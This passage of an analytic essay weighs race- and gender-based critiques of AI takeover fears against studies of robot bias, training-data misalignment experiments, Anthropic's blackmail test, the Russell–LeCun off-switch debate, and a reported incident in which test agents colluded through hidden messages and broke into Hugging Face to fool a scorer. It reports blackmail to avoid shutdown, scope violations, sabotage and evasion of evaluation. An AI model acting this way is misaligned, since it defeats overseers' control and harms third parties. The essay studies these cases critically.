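In a second experiment, He and colleagues added human workers to the pictures and recruited 617 new participants. Some workers fitted a stereotype, such as a Latino builder or a Black athlete, while others did not, such as a white builder or an Asian athlete. These participants were nearly six times as likely as the first group to choose a robot whose skin tone matched the worker's, according to Scientific American.

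When the researchers asked for reasons, many participants said that white robots looked cleaner in a hospital and that dark ones wouldn't show the dirt on a building site. People who doubt that robots' white plastic has to do with race would predict roughly these answers, and some participants were probably just being practical. But dirt can't explain why seeing a Latino builder instead of an empty building site changes which robot somebody picks. The researchers see this as a bias about people carrying over to robots. Participants who saw a worker and then six robots differing only in colour may instead have guessed that they were supposed to match the robot's colour to the worker's.

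The preference for light-colored robots in hospitals and tutoring partly supports Cave and Dihal's idea that white people's long hold on the professions makes professional machines seem white. It is weak evidence about takeover, because these robots are all obedient employees and the participants are in the position of the boss.

Other researchers have found little evidence of racial responses to robots. *A Kind Apart* (Banks and Koban, 2022) varied a humanoid robot's skin tone and its stereotypically male or female traits. Scientific American quotes its conclusion that these had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped the robot. Participants seemed to stereotype it as a robot. Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who observes how people deal with real robots in Europe and Asia, says race has not been a significant factor in what he has seen. He also thinks researchers are applying American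 ideas about race to the rest of the world. Bartneck, whose own study did much to start the debate, says nobody cares about the colour of a washing machine and now warns against sensationalism.

These results are compatible. People seem able to apply racial categories to a robot when colour is the main difference between it and the alternatives, as in the shooting game and the choice of six robots. When they consider a whole robot, its being a robot may matter more. That would count against any reading in which people fear machines because they unconsciously see them as members of some human group.

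### Automation, immigrants and a common enemy

People who put machines in a category of their own may still treat that category as a rival group. Psychologists who study conflict between groups distinguish realistic threats, such as those to jobs and safety, from symbolic threats to a group's values and identity. Strait and colleagues (2017) cite experiments in which people saw very humanlike robots as both kinds of threat, because the robots might take their jobs and made being human seem less special. This scenario is closer to a takeover than a shooting game is, but the threatened group is humanity as a whole, which includes people of every race and gender.

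An important question for the lost-dominance readings is whether people who feel threatened by machines also tend to feel threatened by other people. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, report 12 studies with 31,581 participants in total and find such a connection. In seven of the studies, which used American and European data from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. Four more used surveys and experiments to link this worry to support for restrictive immigration policies. Their analysis suggests that realistic and symbolic threat both help explain the link. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, automation makes jobs seem scarcer and also seems to change the culture, for example by casting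 doubt on the value of hard work.

In one experiment, participants had to decide which employees to lay off. The Association for Psychological Science reports that participants given automation as the reason for the cuts laid off a greater percentage of immigrants than those given restructuring. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Jobs at risk?* describes a similar finding by Antti Kaihovaara and Zhen Im, that the risk of losing one's job to automation affects attitudes to migration much more than the risk of losing it to another country.

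These findings don't confirm that fear of machines and fear of foreigners are the same fear. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz argue that worry about machines makes people more hostile to immigrants, while the lost-dominance reading would require hostility or racial anxiety to make people worry about machines. The survey results are compatible with either direction, or with a general anxiety that causes both, but the layoff experiment supports only the first direction. The machines in these studies also threaten people's wages, as Wiener's mechanical slaves did, and don't try to seize power.

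In *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) found what looks like the opposite result, that robots can make human groups seem closer to one another. The likely reason is that how similar groups seem depends on what they are compared with. A Christian and a Muslim, for example, have nearly everything in common when compared with a robot.

The two papers probably disagree because people can think about robots in two ways. When there are fewer jobs, people compete for the ones that remain, and immigrants are easy to see as rivals. The layoff experiment puts participants in this position because someone must lose their job. When people think of robots as a group that isn't human, the differences between people seem smaller. A worried factory worker could feel both effects, and which is stronger presumably depends on whether he is thinking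 about his job or about what kind of thing a robot is.

There is also evidence that neither effect is very dependable. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people that automation was a far greater threat to their jobs than immigration or trade, to see whether they would stop blaming foreigners. Their views did not shift, as they should have if worry about automation reliably made people more hostile to immigrants or reliably brought them together. Perhaps a few facts about the labour market didn't make anybody much more worried than before.

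A takeover seems more likely to produce Jackson's effect than the scramble for jobs. In the usual story, the machines threaten everyone, and no human group gains by pushing another out. If so, a white person who thinks hard about AI takeover might care less about racial standing. Researchers would have to test this with takeover itself, since the robots in Jackson, Castelo and Gray's title are workers.

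### Who should worry most

The lost-dominance readings imply predictions that surveys can test. If fear of takeover expresses white people's fear of losing their position, white people should fear it more than people of colour who know as much about AI. If it expresses men's fear of losing theirs, men should fear it more than women. White men should fear it most, as Crawford's remark about affluent white men suggests. Among white men, the most frightened should be those who feel they are already losing their position, or who think it natural for some groups to rule others. Psychologists measure this last belief with a questionnaire on social dominance orientation, which is how far a person favours hierarchy between groups.

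The survey would have to ask specifically about takeover, because people who say AI worries them may be thinking of their jobs, their children's homework or fake photographs. It would also have to report results by race and gender together, because an average for all men could hide a large difference between white men and Black men. And it would have to ask what people know about AI, since more men than women work in the field and hear the arguments there.

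Ekaterina Hertog and colleagues found that men were more willing than women to have a robot care for them at home. This is at best weak evidence against the gender reading. If men saw intelligent machines mainly as rivals for their position, one might expect them to be warier of the machines than women are.

If a survey found that women and people of colour feared AI takeover at least as much as white men did, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the public fears takeover because of lost dominance, since most of the people who feared it would have little dominance to lose. Threatened white men might still be more afraid than secure ones, but that would explain only a small part of the public's fear.

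The same result would have little bearing on a claim about a small elite. Crawford and Kielos-Marçal are mostly talking about billionaires, technology executives and the men who advise them. If one American in 100,000 belongs to this group, a survey of 5,000 people would probably include none of them. Other people's opinions would explain almost nothing about why Elon Musk fears AI. To test the elite claim, researchers would have to compare men and women, and white people and others, who hold similar jobs and have read similar things about AI.

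Critics who limit their claim to the elite can no longer use it to explain why films about robot uprisings sell tickets to everybody else, or to dismiss the worries of ordinary voters as white male anxiety. They can still argue that the elite spread its fear to the public through newspapers and films, but that would mean most people have the fear because someone they trusted told them about it.

Even if a survey matched the predictions of the lost-dominance readings, it wouldn't prove them, since white men might simply watch more science fiction. An experiment could test the readings better. Researchers could falsely tell half of a group of men that they had scored low on a test of masculinity, or show half of a group of white people an article about white Americans becoming a minority. They would then ask everyone how likely AI is to take control from people, and how much the prospect frightens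 them. Both questions are needed because an insult might make people gloomier about everything without changing what they expect from machines. Asking about pandemics and nuclear war as well would help show whether any effect was specific to AI.

Researchers could also vary the machine's behaviour and apparent race. HRI Podcast's *Robots And Racism* (2019) describes hiring experiments in which people treated Black and white applicants alike when both were clearly strong or clearly weak, but favoured the white applicant when the qualifications were ambiguous. A robot that delays for several seconds before obeying an order to shut down is more ambiguous than one that attacks someone, and people with strong racial attitudes might judge the delay differently if the robot looked Black, white or of no particular race.

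None of the experiments on shooting, insulting, hiring or competing with robots tests whether racial or gender attitudes cause people to believe in an AI takeover. The shooter studies measure bias but not that belief. The 2017 study of comments counted mentions of takeover but didn't measure the commenters' attitudes to race or gender. The automation studies measure attitudes to immigrants and worry about jobs.

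## Language models trained on uprising stories

Takeover stories may also affect AI systems themselves, because language models learn from human writing that includes *Frankenstein*, film scripts and essays warning that AI will seize power. This is the most direct way fiction could cause misalignment, and researchers have begun to test it. Their experiments examine whether portrayals of AI behaving badly affect models, which is a separate question from whether it matters that the AI resembles a slave, a white conqueror or a dangerous woman.

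### From training text to behaviour

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a language model until it is good at predicting how passages of text continue. To predict well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters act. If computers in fiction usually resist being shut down, a good guess is that the next fictional computer will resist too.

Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant through post-training, which includes RLHF, represented by the shoggoth's smiley mask. They also tell the model that it is an AI, so what it has learned about AIs may apply to the part it plays. Post-training can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what an AI typically does in that kind of text. A model with a real email account could send someone a threat simply because threats suit the story, without resenting anyone.

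Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, made this argument on LessWrong in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout 2025). He was concerned with blog posts about AI risk at least as much as novels, and he thought it would be a "dark irony" if people's worries about evil AI helped to produce it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the effect still "pretty hypothetical".

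Some of the best objections came from Turner's readers. Turner had cited an analysis that estimates which training passages most influenced a given answer. For an answer in which a model preferred to keep running, the top passage was a script about an AI named HAL 9000. Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second was about a man dying of thirst who tries to wave away a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from passages about people, so deleting every story about HAL might not remove it. Another reader, Raemon, expected a sufficiently capable AI to discover for itself that deception is useful, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts.

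A third reader supported Turner with evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers had tested a model using a fictional chicken company called Jones Foods. An early version of Claude 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods as if the company had been involved in its training. So a model can treat a story about an AI as fact about itself, at least when the story is about Claude.

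Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Turner but worried that people would use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who discusses AI risk. Turner then added a note saying pessimists should keep sharing their opinions and developers should change the training instead. That seems right to me, because if a few essays can make a model dangerous, its developers would still have a problem if people stopped writing them.

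### The pretraining experiments

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch and changing only what the training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), making it far smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. They trained others on ordinary text plus a small share of artificial documents in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

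The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether training on the documents also affected the model's choices in situations the documents didn't cover.

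| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

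The last column gives results when the researchers also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

With two options, a model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the model became misaligned, because it also brought the score closer to chance, and it didn't carry over to the held-back questions. The 74 per cent is much better evidence of misalignment. Bad examples at the end of training gave the model a clear preference for the misaligned action, even in situations that the documents didn't cover.

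Post-training removed some of these effects and reversed one. The model trained on bad examples only at the end still chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model, 43 per cent of the time compared with 34. But the model trained on them throughout chose it only 21 per cent of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If they are right, deleting every robot uprising from the training text could be a mistake. Their aligned documents, which often describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, worked far better than deletion.

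None of this isolates the effect of fiction. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI as well as hostile characters such as HAL. The bad examples also mixed research papers and news articles with science fiction passages and film plots. Measuring what fiction contributes would require removing only the stories from one model's training text and only the non-fiction about AI from another's.

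Tice and colleagues also tested pure fiction about a well-behaved AI. They had out-of-copyright novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the targeted documents. The researchers offer several possible reasons, including that most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and that small models may not be able to apply a lesson from an ordinary adventure to a high-stakes dilemma. The first reason would also apply to many uprising novels, so an essay explaining why an AI would resist shutdown may well teach a model more than *R.U.R.* does.

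The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two written options is much simpler than carrying out a long task. They also trained each model only once, so they can't say exactly how much the results would vary by chance. A difference as large as 9 versus 45 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but I wouldn't put much weight on the smaller differences.

### Anthropic and the blackmail test

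In May 2025, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. A year later, Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation," as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

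In *Teaching Claude Why*, the more careful technical account behind this statement, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, or some other part of the training might have encouraged it. Or the training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third, because nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act alone. They think the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in such a story would.

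They report two kinds of evidence for this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. That makes sense if post-training had improved the character called Claude more than AIs in general, though the model still misbehaved quite often under Claude's own name. They also trained models on artificial stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also survived a further round of reinforcement learning.

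Stories about AI can change what a model does, but this doesn't show that stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. No experiment in the main account removes hostile-AI fiction from the training text. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, omits that qualification.

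Training without any fiction worked even better, though on a slightly different measure. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Training on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave had reduced it only to 15 per cent. The gap in post-training was therefore a large part of the problem, whatever the model fell back on.

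The reasoning that Anthropic published from the blackmail test doesn't sound much like a robot rebel either. The model wrote that its main goal is to serve American interests, that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so", and that it must therefore act. This is almost exactly the standard argument for instrumental convergence, which the model could have picked up from science fiction or essays on AI risk, or reached by working the problem out. Blackmail over an affair is a stock plot in stories about people, and HAL, who kills astronauts, never tries it.

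The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. It thinks both kinds of post-training matter much more: training in values, and training in which a model practises problems with checkable answers and developers reinforce whatever succeeds. The second kind could produce misalignment without any influence from fiction, as it did for the agent with the bucket on its head. Kutasov and colleagues accept a version of this point, and don't claim that good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

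The science fiction explanation also fits later misbehaviour poorly. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. An AI villain might sabotage code, but a model is unlikely to have learned to coach whistleblowers from stories like *The Terminator*.

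### What models write about artificial people

If models have absorbed the racial and gender patterns of robot stories, those patterns should appear first in the stories that models write. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compared 250 stories written by American crowdworkers in 2019 with 80 written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story responded to one of two prompts about a human who creates an artificial human. In one prompt the creator falls in love with it, and in the other somebody else does.

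The human writers mostly kept to tradition. They made the creator a woman in 10 per cent of stories, close to the 8 per cent of female makers that Cave and colleagues found in films, and they made the artificial human female in 68.8 per cent. GPT-3.5 often gave its characters no gender and wrote only two female creators in 40 stories. GPT-4 wrote 21 in 40, and a quarter of its stories had a same-sex relationship, compared with 7.3 per cent of the human ones. Across both models, artificial women were still praised for beauty more often than artificial men, 19 times against three, although each group was praised for intelligence 21 times.

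Beguš assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be more egalitarian. If so, post-training can change who does what in a story more easily than it can change the adjectives.

The findings on race bear on Cave and Dihal's argument because they include a comparison with human characters, which Cave and Dihal's evidence lacked. The crowdworkers identified 62.4 per cent of their artificial humans as white, 22 per cent as having no race and 16.8 per cent as something else. They identified 75.2 per cent of the human creators and lovers as white. Even without the artificial humans that had no race, the white share rises only to about 79 per cent, so there is little sign that these writers pictured machines as whiter than people. But they identified the characters' race in a questionnaire after finishing their stories, and some may not have thought about race until then.

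The models never mentioned race in the stories. When Beguš later asked GPT-4 about the characters' race, it described one artificial man as "ethnically ambiguous". It also drew on stereotypes, making a woman half Irish to reflect her artistic passion and half African to reflect her resilience in adversity.

The models had also learned many uprising stories. Beguš tested this by hiding a character's name in an excerpt and prompting the models to supply it, and she concluded that they had memorized the scripts of *The Terminator*, *Metropolis* and *Blade Runner*, among many others. Yet the stories they generated were overwhelmingly positive about technology, and only the human writers made violence a theme. GPT-4 did produce one story involving blackmail, which Beguš counts among its few inventive touches. A model therefore doesn't necessarily reproduce the plots it has learned. However, Beguš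 asked for love stories, and writing a romance is a very different task from acting as an agent that reads a company's email.

Someone could repeat her study with current models and a prompt in which the artificial human turns on its maker, then count the race and gender of makers and rebels. The counts would show whether models write the patterns that critics find in human fiction, but not whether those patterns affect how the models act.

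### Testing the racial and gendered content

Tice and colleagues varied whether the AIs in their documents behaved well, and Kutasov and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AIs. Neither group's main experiments varied the machine's race, its gender or whether it was a slave. These experiments therefore give good evidence that text about AI behaviour can change a model's behaviour and some evidence that fiction can, but no evidence about the features that interest critics who study race and gender.

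The race and status of fictional robots could affect how a model trained on these stories behaves. During post-training, developers repeatedly tell the model that it is a servant, and its training text contains many accounts of servants and slaves who rebelled, most of them human. A model that associates its own role with theirs might behave worse when someone says that a company owns it. Alternatively, a fictional robot's race and status might make no difference once the model has learned that robots disobey.

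An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would write several thousand uprising stories, each in eighteen versions with the same events and ending. In half the versions the machine is a slave whom people sell and punish, and in the other half it has no grievance and is pursuing a goal people gave it. Within each half, the machine would appear Black, white or of no race, and male, female or neither, in every combination. Two more sets of stories would serve as controls, one in which the machines stay loyal and one about human slave revolts with no machines.

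The researchers would then train a separate copy of the same model on each set. This needn't be very expensive. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip for each full model, but their most harmful documents went into a final stage that added only 1 billion tokens, or fragments of text, to 550 billion. Because the differences between the copies might be small, the researchers would need to train each one several times with the stories in a different order, and they could afford to do so.

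Each copy would answer questions like those of Tice and colleagues and take the blackmail test, before and after post-training. Some prompts would describe the model as the company's property and others as a colleague. If only hostility matters, all eighteen uprising sets should make the model behave worse than the loyal stories do, by about the same amount. If slavery matters, the slave stories should do more harm than the others, especially when the prompt describes the model as property, and the human revolts might do some harm by themselves. If race or gender matters, changing only the machine's appearance should change the model's choices. A positive result would still need checking against ordinary training text, where enslaved robots make up a far smaller share.

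## Whether the readings count against the misalignment argument

If uprising stories make AI systems behave worse, the stories add to the risk. The stories would count against the argument for that risk only if one of its premises relied on what they depict, such as a machine that longs to rule, resents its owners or has a humanlike self.

### The premises one by one

The table follows the order in which Joe Carlsmith presents the argument.

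| Premise | Does it assume a wish to dominate, a grievance or a humanlike self? |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI systems that plan, act and understand their own situation | No, though such a system must be able to represent itself |
| Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build them | It assumes ambition, but in people |
| Giving these systems the intended goals is harder than making them look good enough to use | No |
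| Some misaligned systems will seek power over people | No, if power is a means to some other goal |
| Some will gain so much power that humanity permanently loses control | No |
| This would be a catastrophe | No, though some versions assume that people ought to be in charge |

A system can understand its own situation without having a humanlike self, though this is the step where the misalignment argument could most easily assume one. A satnav represents the car it is in without caring whether the car crashes. To work out that it can't finish a job once someone switches it off, a system needs a more elaborate representation of the same kind, but it doesn't need pride or a fear of death.

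The only wish to dominate that the misalignment argument clearly depends on is that of the people who build and buy AI. Kielos-Marçal is right that ambitious men are part of the danger, and people who accept the argument can agree with her.

The lost-dominance critic's case is strongest against the claim that losing control would be a catastrophe. People could object to machines killing everyone without being attached to ruling. But suppose the machines took control and looked after people well, as Hinton hopes his maternal machines would. Someone who still called this a catastrophe would be valuing human rule for its own sake, and a critic could fairly ask whose rule, since most people don't rule anything now. The best answer is probably that people can sometimes get rid of a bad government but could not get rid of the machines.

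The argument therefore doesn't require a humanlike machine, but many people who write about it assume one. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that humanlike conceptions of AI prevailed. Many of these papers took for granted that machines would become conscious. One predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. A case for AI risk that rests on such assumptions can easily be criticized as projection.

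The review doesn't report how many of the 81 papers rest on it, though. It also counts comparisons between people and machines, such as the Turing test, as anthropomorphism, even though scoring a machine on such a test doesn't attribute a motive to it. The sample leaves out books and online essays, where much of the argument first appeared.

### Pinker and LeCun against Russell

Steven Pinker made the charge of projection in 2015, writing that stories of AI dystopia attribute the psychology of alpha males to intelligence itself. He found it telling that prophets of doom rarely imagine an AI that develops along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued similarly in 2019 that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In a later interview quoted by Futurism, LeCun said that if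 the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful.

The readings are right that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to rule. This also follows from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence can go with almost any goal, including harmless ones. The dispute is over whether a machine without that wish could still be dangerous.

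Stuart Russell answered with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public exchange in which he gave it. He describes a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for delivering the coffee. There is some chance that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

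If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is *p*, a robot that ignores the button has an expected reward of 1 − *p*. Pressing it raises that to 1, so the best plan includes pressing the button whenever *p* is above zero. Russell emphasized that he had put in "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

This result comes from a very simple model in which pressing the button has no downside for the robot. If pressing it lowers the robot's expected reward by *c*, because its objective includes a penalty or because people might retaliate, the robot presses only when *p* is greater than *c*. Most of LeCun's and Zador's replies amount to a claim that *c* will be large. LeCun thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards in its objective. He also argued that people could add more safeguards later, and that a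 second machine designed only to stop the first would beat it. Zador pointed out that killing people is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent. He added that an omnipotent one could just as well put a force field around its off switch, and Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that too.

Russell's best example of how intelligent people can choose a bad objective came from LeCun. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, mentioned that the company had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because it had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. LeCun could fairly say that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective, which is how he expects people to deal with AI. But a company can only do this while it still controls the system.

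Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. By then the argument was about engineering and acceptable risk, and no longer about the psychology of alpha males. The charge of projection is fair against people who expect a machine to conquer because clever men do, but it doesn't apply to Russell, whose robot would behave the same way even if its designers had never heard of conquest.

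Zador also thought projection explains why people focus on a robot killing everyone. Humans often resort to killing, but he thought a robot would have many other ways to protect itself. This objection is about which plans we imagine, not the machine's goals, and instrumental convergence doesn't answer it.

### Yudkowsky on monsters and films

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, has warned against projection for almost as long as he has warned about AI. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he described old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed, without noticing, that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would too. The example would suit a feminist critic well. Yudkowsky concludes that people shouldn't expect a machine to hate or love them. It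 might kill them because they are made of atoms it can use for something else, so expecting a clever machine to be kind would repeat the artist's mistake.

In a 2007 essay he criticized what he called generalizing from fictional evidence. He complained that people often begin a discussion of AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if these were cases to learn from. A screenwriter chooses events because they make a good film, so a film is no evidence of what will happen. Watching one should not make anybody more confident of a takeover, or less, so "that's just science fiction" is a poor reply to Russell.

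Some believers in AI risk recognized the problem of projection before the critics who present it as a discovery about them, and tried to state the argument without it. Yudkowsky could still share the bias he warned about, and a critic may still find traces of the pulp monster in his scenarios.

### What follows from where a belief came from

Many critics judge an idea by its history alone. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O’Sullivan traces the idea from Cold War strategists to internet rationalists, effective altruist donors and technology executives, and concludes that the prophecy is "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". It could easily be both, just as a locksmith can profit from warning people about real burglars. Rejecting the warning just because of who gave it would be the genetic fallacy. So would rejecting LeCun's reassurances just because his employer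 was building AI while he was telling people not to fear it.

A debunking argument is more careful, because it is about whether a person is justified in believing something and not whether the thing is true. Applied to AI takeover, it has these steps:

1. Stories, or anxieties about race or gender, caused a person to believe that a takeover is likely.
2. They would have caused the belief whether or not it was true.
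3. The person has no other good reason for it.
4. So the belief is unjustified.

Experiments and surveys have not yet established the causal claim for any large group of people. The second step is plausible for films, since Hollywood would have made *The Terminator* even if AI were perfectly safe. The third step is false for anyone who has followed Russell's reasoning and found it sound. Fear may lead some people to find such reasoning sound, but other people can check it.

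An example with invented numbers shows how much a successful debunking argument achieves. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI will take over, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears experts warn about it, and judges that they would be four times as likely to give this warning if the claim were true as if it were false. Her odds become 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent.

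Next she learns that the experts were repeating what had scared them in films and would have said the same whether or not the claim was true. Their warning no longer counts as evidence, so her odds go back to 1 to 9, or 10 per cent. They don't fall to zero, because she had her 10 per cent before the experts said anything. If she then finds evidence that is independent of the experts and the films, and three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, her odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

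In practice, debunking would usually be partial. If the films explained only some of what the experts said, Anna might still treat their warning as twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which would leave her at 18 per cent. To push her below 10 per cent, a critic would have to show that experts are more likely to give such warnings when there is no danger. O'Sullivan's account could perhaps be developed this way, by arguing that companies advertise only the dangers they don't believe in and would keep quiet about a real one. He doesn't show this, and doing so would take evidence from inside the companies.

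The weakest number in the example is the original 10 per cent. If Anna got that from films as well, she has to choose a new starting probability, and Bayes' theorem, the rule behind these calculations, doesn't supply one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best recent evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's stories or reputation comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Cotra wasn't a neutral observer, since she had argued in 2022 that a takeover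 was likely without specific precautions, but much of what the three report doesn't resemble a takeover story.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use it to obtain a secret string called a flag. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages in folder names in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

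Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended vulnerability. They set out to fool this scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks.

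In an early report in July, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) described the motive a little differently, saying that the models were essentially trying to find the answers to their tests. METR (2026) later broke down the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many had several reasons. 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. None of METR's seven categories of reasons concerns revenge, freedom or power over people.

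These figures are rough. The investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the reasons and didn't have time to check its work. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and Platformer reported that the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deceived them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what caused its actions.

Even so, the attack is a problem for the view that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant and act accordingly. The instructions told the agents to use only the intended vulnerability, and many of them understood that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

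LeCun could reply that he meant safeguards in a machine's objective, not sentences in its instructions, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections for the test. He could also point out that Hugging Face used another AI model to detect and respond to the intruders, much as he had proposed. However, most of the agents had already stopped running, probably because some outside process had killed them, before the company locked out the rest. LeCun also gave the assurance that a robot loses its reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, but this doesn't help when the coffee is impossible to deliver.

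A critic could easily read these transcripts as a slave revolt. In that reading, workers whose owner has kept them apart discover one another in secret, and one exclaims, "We've found other agents!" They organize and give orders, and some sacrifice themselves for the collective by knowingly ruining their own chances of passing so that others can learn from the result.

The agents wanted a pass mark on a measure that came from the people who had set them to work, whereas rebels don't usually risk everything to have an overseer record their task as complete. The investigators also found that the agents rarely thought about hiding from humans. Between three and six considered reporting the misconduct to a human, though none did. The agents' solidarity may have come from training, since one researcher noted that it had taught them to collaborate in some situations. Their language of sacrifice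 could have come from stories in the training text, but nobody has tested this.

The attack shows that capable agents can pursue a goal their makers didn't intend, and can seek access and credentials to reach it while knowing that they lack permission. It wasn't an isolated event. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents defied what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. Developers train their models in similar ways, so these incidents aren't independent evidence, but they make it difficult to blame such behavior on one badly designed test.

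It shows much less about takeover. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had also given a huge number of agents hacking tasks, many of which were unintentionally impossible, and an agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to look for ways to cheat.

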